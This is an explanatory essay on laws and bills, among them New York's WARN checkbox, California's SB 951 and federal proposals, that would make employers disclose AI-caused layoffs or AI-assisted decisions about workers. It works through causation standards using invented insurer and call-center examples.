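# Should firms be required to disclose when AI causes layoffs or makes decisions about people?

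## What firms could be asked to disclose, and the case for asking

AI disclosure rules require employers to state when software has taken over workers' jobs or helped make decisions about workers. Most are recent. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York began asking about AI in layoff notices in 2025, and that California and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2026. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, counts six bills on AI and the labor market that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Some disclosure rules concern why jobs disappeared and others concern how a firm treated a particular person, though the two are easily confused.

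An invented example helps distinguish the disclosures a firm could be asked to make. Calder Mutual, an insurer, employs 300 full-time people in one office, in a state with no layoff-notice law of its own. It installs an AI system that reads claims and drafts payment decisions, and cuts 120 jobs. To choose the 120, it runs a program that ranks all 300 employees on output and error rates, and managers approve the resulting list. The laid-off employees get a link to a chatbot that answers questions about severance pay and health coverage.

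Calder could make a different disclosure about its use of AI at each of these points. A *layoff-cause disclosure* is an employer's statement that AI or other automation led to job cuts. Here, Calder would announce that the claims system took over the work of 120 people. A *decision notice* tells a person that software made, or helped make, a decision about them, so Calder would tell each employee on the list about the ranking program. An *interaction notice* tells a person that they are dealing with an AI system, or with content it made. Calder could give this notice in one line at the top of the chat window.

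Either duty can apply without the other. If Calder had cut 120 jobs because it lost its largest client, it would have no automation to report as the cause, but its employees would still have an interest in knowing that a program ranked them. If it had installed the claims system and then laid people off strictly by seniority, it would have automation to report but no ranking by a program to disclose. Actual laws can also separate the two duties. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, California's new law requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. That wording would seem not to cover a firm that lost business and used software only to choose whom to lay off.

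A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, concerns how the company chose which employees to lay off. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*, report that the plaintiffs were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whom Meta said in May 2026 it would lay off. The plaintiffs allege that Meta used internal AI systems, keystroke monitoring and algorithmically assisted performance rankings to decide who would go. Meta replied that people made these decisions, not AI. Even a frank statement from Meta about why it was cutting 8,000 jobs would not have settled the dispute over how it decided who would lose them.

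### Who receives the statement, and what they could do with it

A laid-off claims handler who learns that software now does claims work at Calder has some reason to doubt that rival insurers will keep hiring claims handlers, so she might retrain instead of applying for the same job elsewhere. This is roughly the hope behind the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill that would add a statement about AI to some layoff notices. The office of Sen. Hickenlooper, one of the bill's sponsors, says the change would give employees "basic information". That provision would not give laid-off workers extra pay, training or time. Workers who lost jobs to foreign competition have had more to gain from learning the cause. In 2013, when the Congressional Research Service published its primer *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, they could qualify for training under a federal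 program called Trade Adjustment Assistance. The PREPARE Act would not create a similar program for AI but would require a study of how one might work.

Government agencies could use the statement differently, by combining it with thousands of comparable ones to see which occupations are shrinking and where retraining money should go. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), another Senate bill, is meant to collect this kind of data. It would require publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies chosen by the Labor Department to report to the department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained substantially because of AI. It would not require employers to inform workers, so Calder could comply fully without telling its 120 former employees anything.

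At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the labor researcher Liya Palagashvili said that the data on young workers in exposed fields looked "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs" (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026). If that is right, a rule confined to layoff notices would miss much of the effect, because firms don't send notices about people they never hired. The Clarity Act would account for this by also requiring firms to count the vacant positions they decided not to fill because of AI. Another witness, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions, "so that we compare apples to apples".

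Finally, the public includes voters, reporters, customers and people choosing a career. They cannot do anything about the 120 jobs at Calder, but they can judge the firm and support or oppose policies. Disclosure that suits them may not suit the statisticians, because a firm will probably speak more freely to an agency that keeps its answers confidential than to one that publishes them under its name. The PREPARE Act includes a voluntary data-sharing program based on that assumption. The data would stay confidential, regulators could not use them for enforcement, and voters would see only totals.

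### The existing federal notice

American law already requires some employers to notify two of these audiences before large layoffs, so several of the new rules build on that requirement. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN Act, which Congress passed in 1988, covers businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting most part-time workers. They must give 60 days' written notice before a mass layoff or a plant closing that eliminates at least 50 jobs at a single site. A mass layoff means the loss, within 30 days, of at least 500 jobs at one site, or of at least 50 jobs if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce.

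Calder's 120 cuts are 40 percent of its office, so it must give WARN notice. If the office had 400 people, the same 120 cuts would be 30 percent, and Calder would not have to give notice unless it was shutting down a whole unit. That exception could matter a good deal for automation. Under the Labor Department's regulations, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), a "plant closing" includes the shutdown of an operating unit, which can be a single distinct work function. Closing the entire claims department would probably qualify even in a much larger office.

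The employer sends the notice to each affected employee, or to the union if there is one, and to the state's office for displaced workers and the chief elected official of the local government. An employee without a union learns whether the cut is permanent, when it will take effect, whether senior staff may displace junior ones, and whom to call with questions. The officials receive, or can ask to see, the job titles and the number of people in each. The employer doesn't have to tell anyone why it is cutting the jobs. Congress wanted to give workers time to find other jobs or retrain, and states and towns time to prepare, and knowing the date helps them do that more than knowing the reason.

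The federal rules call for reasons only in a few cases. An employer that gives less than 60 days' notice must briefly explain why, for instance by citing a client's sudden cancellation. One that postpones a layoff by less than 60 days should give its reasons for the delay. And one that makes several small rounds of cuts within 90 days can avoid having them added together if it shows that they had "separate and distinct" causes. These provisions are unlikely to reveal automation. Reasons regularly appear only in explanations for short notice, and AI will seldom be the reason given there, because a firm that spends months installing a claims system can hardly call the resulting layoffs unforeseeable.

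WARN notices are also a weak foundation for national statistics. They go to states and localities rather than a federal agency, so there is no central source of data, as the Congressional Research Service has pointed out. It cited a 2003 study in which Congress's audit office collected 5,349 notices from the states and could match only 717 of them, 13 percent, to a specific layoff or closing. The auditors also found 1,257 events that seemed to require a notice but had none on file. Enforcement depends on lawsuits by workers, unions or local governments, and an employer that failed to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits. Adding a question about AI to the notice would inform the workers who receive it, but a count of jobs lost to AI based on the answers would have all these gaps. That is an argument for separate reports like those in the Clarity Act.

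### Five premises

Why ask firms to name the cause at all? The sponsors of the bills usually answer in a sentence. "Good policy starts with good data," said Senator Mark Warner in the announcement of the Clarity Act from Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). His co-sponsor, Josh Hawley, said there that Americans need "an accurate understanding" of AI's effect on the workforce, so that AI can be made to work for them. Warner's sentence could be satisfied by a statistical office with good figures. Hawley's needs a public that has absorbed them. Drawn out in full, and taken a step further than either senator took it, the case for layoff-cause disclosure has five premises:

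1. The cause can be identified: for a given layoff, someone can tell whether AI led to it.
2. Firms will report that cause truthfully.
3. The people and agencies that receive the report can use it.
4. The public now blames the wrong causes for lost jobs.
5. Correcting that blame improves the political response.

Identifying layoffs caused by AI is harder than the Calder example suggests, because there the software plainly took over the work. If premiums had also fallen by a tenth that year, it would be hard to tell whether Calder would have cut 120 jobs without the software, or 70, or none. A law has to set how large a part AI must play before the duty applies (its *causation standard*), and the firm then has to judge what it would have done without AI. The PREPARE Act would ask firms for a good-faith estimate of the percentage of job losses attributable to AI, with guidance from the Labor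 Department on how to make one. GovAI considers it an open question whether such estimates are reliable. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, from an association of human-resources professionals, raises the same doubt about New York's rule.

Even a firm that knows why it cut jobs may have reasons to misstate the cause. It might keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Or it might blame AI for cuts it made mainly because business was poor, a practice called *AI washing*, in order to look modern instead of weak. What firms report also seems to depend on where they report it. Giella writes that employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, while no WARN notice in New York had cited it in the year after the state began to ask.

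Whether recipients can use the report depends on who they are, as the claims handler and the statistician show. The case for better statistics requires only that firms can identify the cause of layoffs and report it honestly, and that an agency can use the reports. It would hold even if voters understood the labor market perfectly.

The political argument needs two more claims. The first is that people who lose work to software, or who watch others lose it, now direct their anger elsewhere, perhaps at imports, immigrants or the party in power. The second is that better information would lead them to a better response. The most persuasive example is a former Calder employee who blames immigration and may vote for tighter borders, which will not bring back a job that software does. But once correctly informed, she might turn against the technology as a whole or against the firm, or she might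 change her mind about the cause and still vote the same way. Whether any of these would be an improvement is partly a question of values, and people disagree a good deal about what "improves" means in the fifth premise.

This argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 33 percent (0.8⁵). The premises aren't independent, though, and this is a problem for supporters because if firms report falsely, disclosure can leave the public worse informed than no disclosure would. AI washing would shift blame for layoffs onto software that did little to cause them. A long run of official notices in which no firm mentions AI might persuade voters that automation eliminates no jobs, and they could cite a government source for that belief.

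### Why decision notices need a different argument

The usual reason for telling people that software helped make a decision about them is that they may want to contest it. The employee whom Calder's program ranked 290th out of 300 may have a legal claim if the program counted her three months of medical leave as three months of low output, but she can hardly raise it without knowing that a program was used. The Meta plaintiffs make the same complaint about leave, alleging in their lawsuit, as quoted by Ortutay and Olson, that some of the scores "cannot be accumulated by an employee who is on protected medical or family leave".

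This argument relies on the first three premises but not the other two, so it doesn't depend on whom the public blames for unemployment or how anyone votes. AI's role is also easier to identify in one respect. To say whether AI caused the layoffs, Calder must work out what it would have done without the claims system, but to say whether it used ranking software, it need only check its own records. It is harder to decide whether the software "helped". Calder's managers approved the list, and a firm in that position may sincerely believe that people made the decision, even if they changed nothing on the list. The firm also has a motive to believe this, because a notice that admits the software's role could become evidence against it in court.

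The value of a notice depends on what the employee can do with it. In the Meta case, a federal judge refused to halt the layoffs but did not decide the merits, as Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* reports. The plaintiffs have also signed arbitration agreements, which keep them from bringing a class action or going before a jury. Arbitration is confidential, so a worker who proves that a system discriminates can't share the finding with colleagues whom the same system ranked, as the employment lawyer Christine Webber explains in HRD's *How hard is it to prove AI-driven layoffs?*. A decision notice would spare such workers from having to prove that software was involved, but each would still have to show individually that it treated them unlawfully.

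Interaction notices require much less of a firm. Calder knows whether a chatbot or a person is answering, and it can disclose this without a theory of causes or of voting. An employee who knows that a chatbot told her the deadline for extending her health coverage can decide to confirm the date with a person before relying on it.

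## When AI can be said to have caused a layoff

The case for disclosure assumes that someone can tell whether AI led to a given layoff. How hard that is depends on what "led to" means, and lawyers can define it in several ways.

The most familiar test of causation is the *but-for* test, under which a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about employers who fired gay and transgender workers, Justice Gorsuch described the test as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. Most events have several but-for causes. Gorsuch gives the example of a collision between a driver who ran a red light and one who failed to signal a turn. Both mistakes are but-for causes because the crash would not have happened if either driver had driven properly.

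Legislatures can require more than this, and Gorsuch listed some of the ways Congress has done so. The word "solely" requires a *sole cause*, with nothing else contributing. "Primarily because of" requires a *primary cause*, the main one among several. Congress has also required less. Since 1991, workers have been able to win some discrimination cases by showing that a trait such as sex was a "motivating factor" in the employer's decision, even if the employer would have done the same thing anyway.

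A *substantial cause* need not be the main one, but it has to be more than trivial. How much more is unclear unless the law gives a number, as California's Labor Code does for psychiatric injuries at work. It defines a substantial cause as at least 35 to 40 percent of the causation from all sources, and courts have read "predominant" in the same section as more than 50 percent. Justice Simons (2010), in *San Francisco Unified School District v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board*, applied the substantial-cause standard to a teacher's claim. A medical evaluator had attributed 51 percent of her injury to classroom teaching, 34 percent to her principal's reprimands and evaluations, and 15 percent to her personal life. The school district would have owed her nothing if the principal's good-faith actions had been a substantial cause. It argued that only causes at work should count, which would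 have raised the principal's share to 40 percent. The court counted every cause, so the share stayed at 34 percent, one point below the minimum, and the teacher kept her compensation.

Such figures can look more exact than they are. In *South Coast Framing v. WCAB*, a California Supreme Court case, a doctor who had to say how much one drug contributed to a man's death compared the exercise to "throwing a dart at a dartboard". The WCAB, the state's workers' compensation appeals board, accepts approximate percentages, but only from experts who explain their reasoning and don't speculate. The share due to one cause should be easier to estimate for layoffs than for injuries, because a firm can at least measure its work and count its workers.

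### A call center that cuts 370 jobs

Suppose a call center employs 1,000 people. Demand falls by 10 percent, so 900 people could answer the remaining calls. The firm also installs an AI system that handles 30 percent of those calls, which leaves work for 630, so the firm lays off the other 370. How many of those 370 jobs did AI eliminate?

Counting the fall in demand first attributes 270 job losses to the software, the difference between 900 and 630. Counting the software first gives 300, because handling 30 percent of the original calls would have cut the staff from 1,000 to 700 before demand fell. The counts differ by the 30 jobs that either change would have eliminated by itself. The people in those jobs used to answer calls that no longer come in, and that the software would have handled if they had.

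Philosophers call an outcome like this *overdetermined*. The usual example is a house that burns down when two fires reach it at once, each large enough to destroy it. Strangely, neither fire counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. In the call center, the same test attributes 270 job losses to AI, 70 to the fall in demand, and 30 to neither. Some legal theorists prefer to ask whether a factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Both fires are causes on that test, but it counts the 30 jobs twice, attributing 300 job losses to AI and 100 to demand when only 370 people were laid off.

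The *Shapley value* avoids both problems by splitting the 30 jobs equally. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide what a group earns together among its members. Each member's share is the average of what they add on joining the group, taken over every possible order of joining. Two causes have only two orders, so AI's share is the average of 270 and 300, which is 285, and demand's is the average of 100 and 70, which is 85. The shares add up to the full 370. But this is a rule for fair division, and no investigation could discover which 15 of the 30 jobs were lost to AI.

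The choice of method hardly matters for this firm, but it would matter a good deal if the example changed slightly. In the last column of the table, demand falls by 20 percent and AI handles only 10 percent of the remaining calls, so the firm needs 720 people and cuts 280.

| How AI's effect is counted | Original case: 370 cuts | Altered case: 280 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| After the fall in demand | 270 (73%) | 80 (29%) |
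| Before the fall in demand | 300 (81%) | 100 (36%) |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 285 (77%) | 90 (32%) |

In the original case, AI is the primary cause however the jobs are counted, and so it is also a substantial cause. It is not the sole cause, since 70 of the jobs would have been lost even without AI but would have survived if demand had held up. In the altered case, AI is never the primary cause, and whether its share reaches 35 percent depends on the order in which the causes are counted.

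The but-for test is less straightforward, even in the original case, because the result depends on the outcome in question. Without AI, the firm would have cut 100 jobs instead of 370, so AI is a but-for cause of the layoff's size. But California treats the loss of 50 jobs within 30 days at a site of this size as a mass layoff, so the firm would have had a mass layoff under state law even without AI. Under the federal WARN Act, AI is a but-for cause of the mass layoff, because 370 jobs are more than a third of the workforce and 100 are well below that threshold.

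Attributing layoffs to AI also requires an assumption about what the firm would have done without it. The figures so far assume that people would have kept answering every call. The firm might instead have bought an ordinary phone menu that handled 10 percent of calls. It would then have needed 810 people, and AI would account for only 180 of the 370 cuts, or 49 percent. AI would no longer be the primary cause, even though the software and the layoffs are the same. Changing this assumption moves AI's share by 24 percentage points, while changing the order of counting moves it by 8. A law can remove this particular difficulty by treating other automation, including the phone menu, the same way as AI.

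### How California settled on its wording

California's new law does treat them the same way, but its drafters had more trouble deciding how large a part the technology must play. Senator Reyes introduced the law as Senate Bill 951 in February 2026, and the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that the final causation standard matches the original. The first draft covered job losses caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation. In March Reyes changed this to "in whole or primarily". Employers' groups still objected. According to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, they argued that "vague causation standards" would leave firms defending routine software decisions in court.

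In May Reyes narrowed the standard again, to "in whole", and made the same change to the bill's separate rule on firms that stopped hiring. According to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026), a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce called that change one of two "modest improvements" but continued to oppose the bill.

Under a literal reading of "in whole", the law would have covered almost no layoffs. The call center's layoff would not have qualified, because falling demand was also a cause. Even a firm with steady demand automates partly because of software prices, its workers' wages, and its managers' willingness to dismiss people, and each of these can be a but-for cause of the layoff. A union might have replied that the call center's 270 AI-related cuts were a separate layoff caused entirely by AI. The employer would have answered that it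 ordered one layoff for two reasons.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, objected to the new wording before a hearing on July 1. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), it wrote that the bill rested on "a fact that is nearly impossible to establish". It argued that economic conditions, budgets, restructuring and market demand interact with new technology in ways that "resist clean attribution". It also pointed to New York, where none of more than 160 notices had attributed a layoff solely to AI.

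In its analysis, the committee agreed that it was "unlikely that any layoff will ever be solely due to AI". The group almost certainly did not want a broader duty, but its objection led to one. Reyes accepted an amendment that restored "in whole or in substantial part", and those words became law in September.

This reply solves the problem of ruling out every other cause, because firms no longer have to. But they now have to weigh the causes against each other, which can be harder. Under "in whole", a firm that found one other cause knew at once that the duty didn't apply. Now it must estimate AI's share to decide whether AI caused the layoff "in substantial part", and the law provides neither a percentage nor a method. The 35 to 40 percent figure applies only to psychiatric injuries. A court might use it for layoffs, but nothing in the new law requires this.

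The interaction the Leadership Group describes is real, but it doesn't always make attribution hard. In the call center it accounts for 30 of the 370 jobs, too few to change the answer. Attribution becomes a serious problem when AI's share is close to the threshold, or when a firm has no good idea what it would have done without AI. New York's notices are weak evidence that attribution is impossible, because a firm that knows the cause may still prefer not to disclose it.

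### When AI's role is indirect

The California law applies only when the technology causes a layoff by "replacing or automating employment positions", and in several of the best-known layoffs of 2026 it is unclear whether AI caused the job cuts in this way. If it contributed only in other ways, the law doesn't apply, even if its part was large.

Block, the payments company, comes closest to the simple case. In February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, tied the loss of 40 percent of its jobs to AI in a post on X, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Dorsey wrote that the business was strong and that gross profit was still growing. If so, Block had no fall in demand like the call center's. But he also mentioned a change in team structure, writing that the company's AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", were "enabling a new way of working". The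 California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 951, described Dorsey as saying explicitly that Block would use AI to automate work, but the quoted passage does not go that far. If six people with AI tools can now do what ten did before, the other four have lost their jobs to AI in the ordinary sense, but it would be hard to name the positions that the software fills. Block could argue that it had reorganized its teams without automating anyone's position. The wording allows that argument, though the distinction seems to me too convenient to do much to persuade a court.

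When Amazon announced 16,000 layoffs in January, it said in a blog post that it needed them to make decisions faster, according to the committee's summary. That reason doesn't mention AI, but the labor federation lists Amazon among the companies that announced AI-related cuts in 2025. Amazon may have needed fewer managers because software had taken over part of their work, or it may simply have had too many. The stated reason fits both explanations, and an outsider can't apply the but-for test without knowing what Amazon would have done without AI.

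**Cuts that pay for AI.** Oracle laid off about 30,000 people in late March, roughly 18 percent of its workforce, reportedly to fund AI infrastructure. Meta reportedly planned layoffs both to offset its infrastructure spending and to prepare for the efficiency of AI-assisted workers. The committee cites Forbes and Reuters for these motives but quotes neither company, so they are weaker evidence than Dorsey's post. If the reports are right, AI spending was a but-for cause of Oracle's layoffs and quite possibly the primary one. But that doesn't mean AI replaced the workers, since Oracle would have needed the cash just as much to build a new headquarters. The California law seems to exclude such cuts, because the notice must list the job functions that the technology will automate, and a firm in this position might have none to list. That exclusion suits a laid-off worker who is deciding whether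 to retrain, since other employers may still want her skills, but it is less helpful to a voter who wants to know whether the AI boom is causing job losses.

**Cuts made in advance.** Meta's second purpose raises a different problem. If the call center lays off 270 people in January because a supplier has promised it a working system by June, and the system never works, AI has replaced no one. But the managers' belief about AI was still a but-for cause of the layoffs, since they would have kept the staff without it. The California law refers to functions that "will be automated", which appears to allow for expected automation. Any notice sent 60 days ahead is partly a forecast, and even an honest forecast can be wrong. The state would count 270 jobs as lost to AI, even though the call center might be hiring for all of them by the fall.

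The call center could also shrink to 630 people without layoffs, by not replacing those who leave. Burns (2026), in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, points out that California's layoff notices might miss this. The causal question is the same, but there is less evidence for checking the answer, because the firm has no list of dismissed workers, only vacancies it might have advertised. An earlier version of SB 951 would have required firms to notify the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation. In August, legislators replaced that requirement with a study. The study covers cases where AI caused the end of hiring "in whole or in part", a looser standard than the one for layoffs. That is reasonable, since researchers can set doubtful cases aside later, while an employer has to decide whether to send a notice.

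**Work moved abroad.** Suppose that AI translation lets people in a country with lower wages answer the call center's calls, and the firm moves 200 jobs there. Wages were always lower in that country, but the language barrier kept the work at home. Both the software and the wage difference are necessary for any of the jobs to move. AI therefore accounts for all 200 jobs if it is counted last, none if it is counted first, and 100 on the Shapley average. That is exactly half, which would make AI a substantial cause but not a primary one. The order of counting matters far more here than in the original example, where it barely changed the result. Since a person still does each job, AI has arguably not replaced any position. California already requires notice when a call center moves to a foreign country, so the workers would learn about the move, but not that AI had made it possible.

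**A rival's automation.** A call center that uses no AI might lose a client to a competitor whose software lets it charge less, and lay off 100 people as a result. Those people would still have their jobs if the competitor had not automated, but their employer may not know why the client left. The California law's definition for the hiring study refers to "the employer's use" of AI, while its rule on layoffs does not say whose AI system it means, so a lawyer could argue that the rule covers these layoffs. In practice, the call center has no AI system to describe and can't list functions it will automate, and it would probably attribute the layoffs to lost business.

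The same problem may affect the original call center. Its 10 percent fall in demand could have come from a recession, or from customers asking chatbots that the firm doesn't run. If chatbots caused the fall, AI accounts for all 370 jobs, but an honest manager with perfect records of the firm's own software might report only 270.

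## Laws and bills that make layoff notices name AI

New York was the first state to ask employers whether automation caused their layoffs. Since March 2025, the WARN notice form that employers file with the state's Department of Labor has included a checkbox for layoffs due to technological innovation or automation. Employers that tick it are then supposed to name the technology, such as AI or robots.

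The legislature did not amend New York's WARN Act, so the same layoffs require notice as before. The state's act covers smaller firms than the federal one, starting at 50 full-time employees. It applies to some layoffs of as few as 25 people and requires 90 days' notice instead of the federal act's 60.

Changing the form was quick, but it gave the state little power to require an answer. New York can fine an employer that doesn't give notice on time, but one that gave notice on time and left the box empty could argue that it had complied with the statute. The form also doesn't define when AI counts as a cause, so the managers of the call center that cut 370 jobs would have to decide whether software that eliminated about 270 of them was enough reason to tick the box. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney whom Giella interviewed, wants the state to explain what counts and whether an answer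 is mandatory.

### What California requires

California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, adds to what employers must include in notices under the state's WARN Act. The additions apply when AI or other automated technology caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The WARN Act covers sites with at least 75 employees and already requires 60 days' notice before a firm lays off 50 or more people within 30 days, closes a site, or moves it at least 100 miles.

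Under the enacted text, the call center would have to add four things to its notice. It would put the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top and give the number, occupation and location of the layoffs substantially due to automation, for example 270 phone agents at its one site. It would also list the functions the technology will take over, such as answering billing questions, and identify the "specific category or type" of system, perhaps a voice assistant.

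Under the looser standard, the call center doesn't need an exact count to know that the duty applies, because AI's part was substantial on every way of counting. But it does need a number for the second item in the notice, and the defensible answers run from 270 to 300. The law does not specify which to use. If firms choose differently, the state will add together figures that measure slightly different things.

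The notice goes to the workers losing their jobs, the state's Employment Development Department, the area's workforce board, and the head of each city and county government involved. The department must then publish a summary of these notices on its website and a statewide summary every quarter. So a single document is meant to serve workers, agencies and the public, whose needs differ. The list of functions is the most useful part for a laid-off phone agent, but a statistician would probably rather have a clear rule on counting than that list.

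### What the legislature took out

The bill that Senator Reyes introduced in February would have done more for workers. Drafts collected by CalMatters show that it required 90 days' notice and applied once automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Employers with more than 100 workers would have had to give displaced workers a *right of first bid*, meaning a first chance at other open positions in the firm. During the notice period, an employer could not have fired a displaced worker without good cause.

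The final law contains none of this. The right of first bid is probably the largest loss, because it was the only provision that offered displaced workers a possible job as well as information. For example, a claims handler at a large insurer could have bid for a fraud investigation job before the firm advertised it to outsiders. Public employers objected that this right would conflict with civil-service rules on examinations and seniority, and the final law does not cover public employers.

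The legislature also removed the requirement to name the vendor. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill in July, it required employers to name whoever "developed, sold, or leased" the system. The version that passed on August 31 requires them to name only the type of system. Researchers will therefore be able to count layoffs due to voice assistants but not to compare one vendor's assistant with another's.

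The third major cut was the hiring-freeze notice, which would have required a firm to list the jobs it was leaving unfilled because of AI or face a penalty of up to $500 a day. The firm would also have had to give its "justification" for using the AI tool, according to a June analysis from the California Legislature. In place of the notice, the Employment Development Department must report to legislators on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

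That report could be thin. The law requires the department to cover only "one or more" of four subjects: recommendations for a future notice requirement, hiring trends in occupations exposed to AI, how businesses use AI, and existing research. A review of existing studies would therefore be enough. Employers also have no duty to supply data for the report, so the department will have to use what it already has or can persuade firms to provide.

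The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 951, praised it as part of "the strongest AI guardrails anywhere in the country". It described the law itself more modestly, as giving workers "additional information" about layoffs caused by AI and ordering a study.

### When the law starts

SB 951 appears to take effect on January 1, 2027, not in July 2027 as Giella reports. The enacted text sets no effective date, so the general rule applies. Under that rule, which Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600* reproduces, an ordinary California statute takes effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day period from its enactment. SB 951 was enacted on September 30, so its 90-day period ends on December 29. The Senate Committee on Appropriations also gave the January 1, 2027 date when it analyzed the bill in May.

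The July date may belong to a different law, SB 947, which restricts the use of software to discipline and fire workers. Newsom signed it on the same day. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

A firm that wants to cut jobs in mid-February 2027 has to send its notices in mid-December, before the new contents are mandatory. SB 951 has no transition rule for such cases, so it is unclear whether those notices need the new contents. Including them is the cautious choice. The state's Employment Development Department warned in May that the computer changes it needed could make the January date "operationally infeasible", though it was planning for a broader bill that included the hiring-freeze notice.

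### Whether a false or missing statement is punishable

The law has no specific penalty for an employer that omits the AI statement or gets it wrong. SB 951 changed the section on what a notice must contain but not the penalty sections, as Littler confirms. Those sections penalize an employer that "fails to give notice". Such an employer can owe each worker back pay and medical costs for up to 60 days. It can also owe the state up to $500 a day, unless it pays the workers within three weeks.

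An employer's liability for omitting the AI statement therefore depends on whether a notice without it still counts as notice. Suppose the call center sends its 370 workers a timely notice that is complete except that it doesn't mention AI. The employer would argue that it gave notice, since the workers had their 60 days to look for other jobs. The workers would answer that the statute forbids a mass layoff without the notice it describes, and that they never received that notice. If each worker earns $200 a day, the employer could owe as much as $4.4 million (370 × $200 × 60) if a court agreed with the workers, or nothing if it agreed with the employer.

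The employer's reading seems somewhat stronger. Back pay compensates workers for days of notice they did not get, and these workers got all of them. The federal act's rules also excuse minor, inadvertent errors in a notice. But a deliberate omission is neither minor nor inadvertent, and workers who win can recover attorneys' fees, so some lawyer will probably try the workers' argument.

A false statement would be harder to challenge than a missing one, because workers would first have to prove that AI played a substantial part, and the evidence would be in the employer's planning documents. California's Labor Commissioner has authority to examine an employer's books in an investigation under the act, so the office could check a suspicious notice even if no worker sued. It is unclear whether it will have the staff to do this. Its parent agency, the Department of Industrial Relations, expected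 enforcement of the broader May version to cost more than $300,000 a year.

### Connecticut

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 requires WARN notices to address whether job cuts are connected to "AI deployment or other technological changes", according to Giella. Most of the act covers other matters, including notices to job applicants and employees when software helps make decisions about them. Governor Lamont signed it in June 2026, and it took effect in October, three months before California's law should start.

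If "connected to" is close to the statutory wording, the clause covers layoffs that California's would not. Oracle's reported cuts to pay for AI infrastructure were connected to AI deployment even if no software took over the work. So was a call center's decision to move 200 jobs abroad because AI translation had made the move possible. Under a broad clause, employers don't have to estimate AI's share, but their answers give less information about how many jobs AI replaced. Fifty such notices from Connecticut and ten from California would not show that automation had eliminated more jobs in Connecticut.

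### Bills that would collect reports instead

New York's legislature has passed a bill, the AI Labor Information Act, that would rely much less on layoff notices. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report to the state labor department every year on how AI has affected their workforce. They would count employees displaced by AI, positions they chose not to refill, and hours they cut. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they would also count the jobs and hours that AI added. The department would publish an annual analysis by sector, region and business size.

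This would fill several gaps in the layoff notices, which leave out unfilled vacancies and most cuts in hours. Counting new jobs also matters, since a state that counts only losses can't tell whether AI is shrinking an industry or reorganizing it. However, an individual worker wouldn't learn whether AI caused her own layoff, because the figures would cover her whole industry and appear the following year.

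The bill passed the Senate 38–22 and the Assembly 105–35, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). It was still awaiting Governor Hochul's signature on August 27, and there seem to be no later reports that she has signed or vetoed it.

| | New York's WARN form | California's SB 951 | New York's AI Labor Information Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A layoff that requires a state WARN notice | A layoff that requires a state WARN notice, if automation caused it in whole or in substantial part | None; certain employers report every year |
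| Content | A checkbox and the name of the technology | Number, occupation and location of layoffs; functions; type of system | Jobs and hours lost and gained; unfilled positions; purposes and oversight of AI |
| Recipient | State labor department | Workers, state and local officials | State labor department |
| Publication | State posts layoff notices online | Summary of notices and quarterly statewide summary | Annual analysis by sector, region and size |
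| Penalty | None specific to the answer | None specific to the AI statement | $500 a day for failing to report |

In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would set up a similar national system and make a summary of firms' reports public. Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, introduced a House version of the Senate bill in June 2026. The PREPARE Act would instead add to federal WARN notices, as California did with its state notices. In GovAI's brief, Mittal and Manning questioned the PREPARE Act's percentage estimates. Their doubt also applies to the Clarity Act's counts, because a firm can't count layoffs "substantially" due to AI without first estimating AI's share. These bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then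 have to reintroduce them.

### The objection that AI is being singled out

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that SB 951 would create an "asymmetric and disproportionate compliance burden". A firm that cuts 100 jobs because of software would owe its workers more than a firm that cuts 100 jobs because it lost a client. Both groups of workers lose their jobs, and the second group may be worse off if its industry is in recession.

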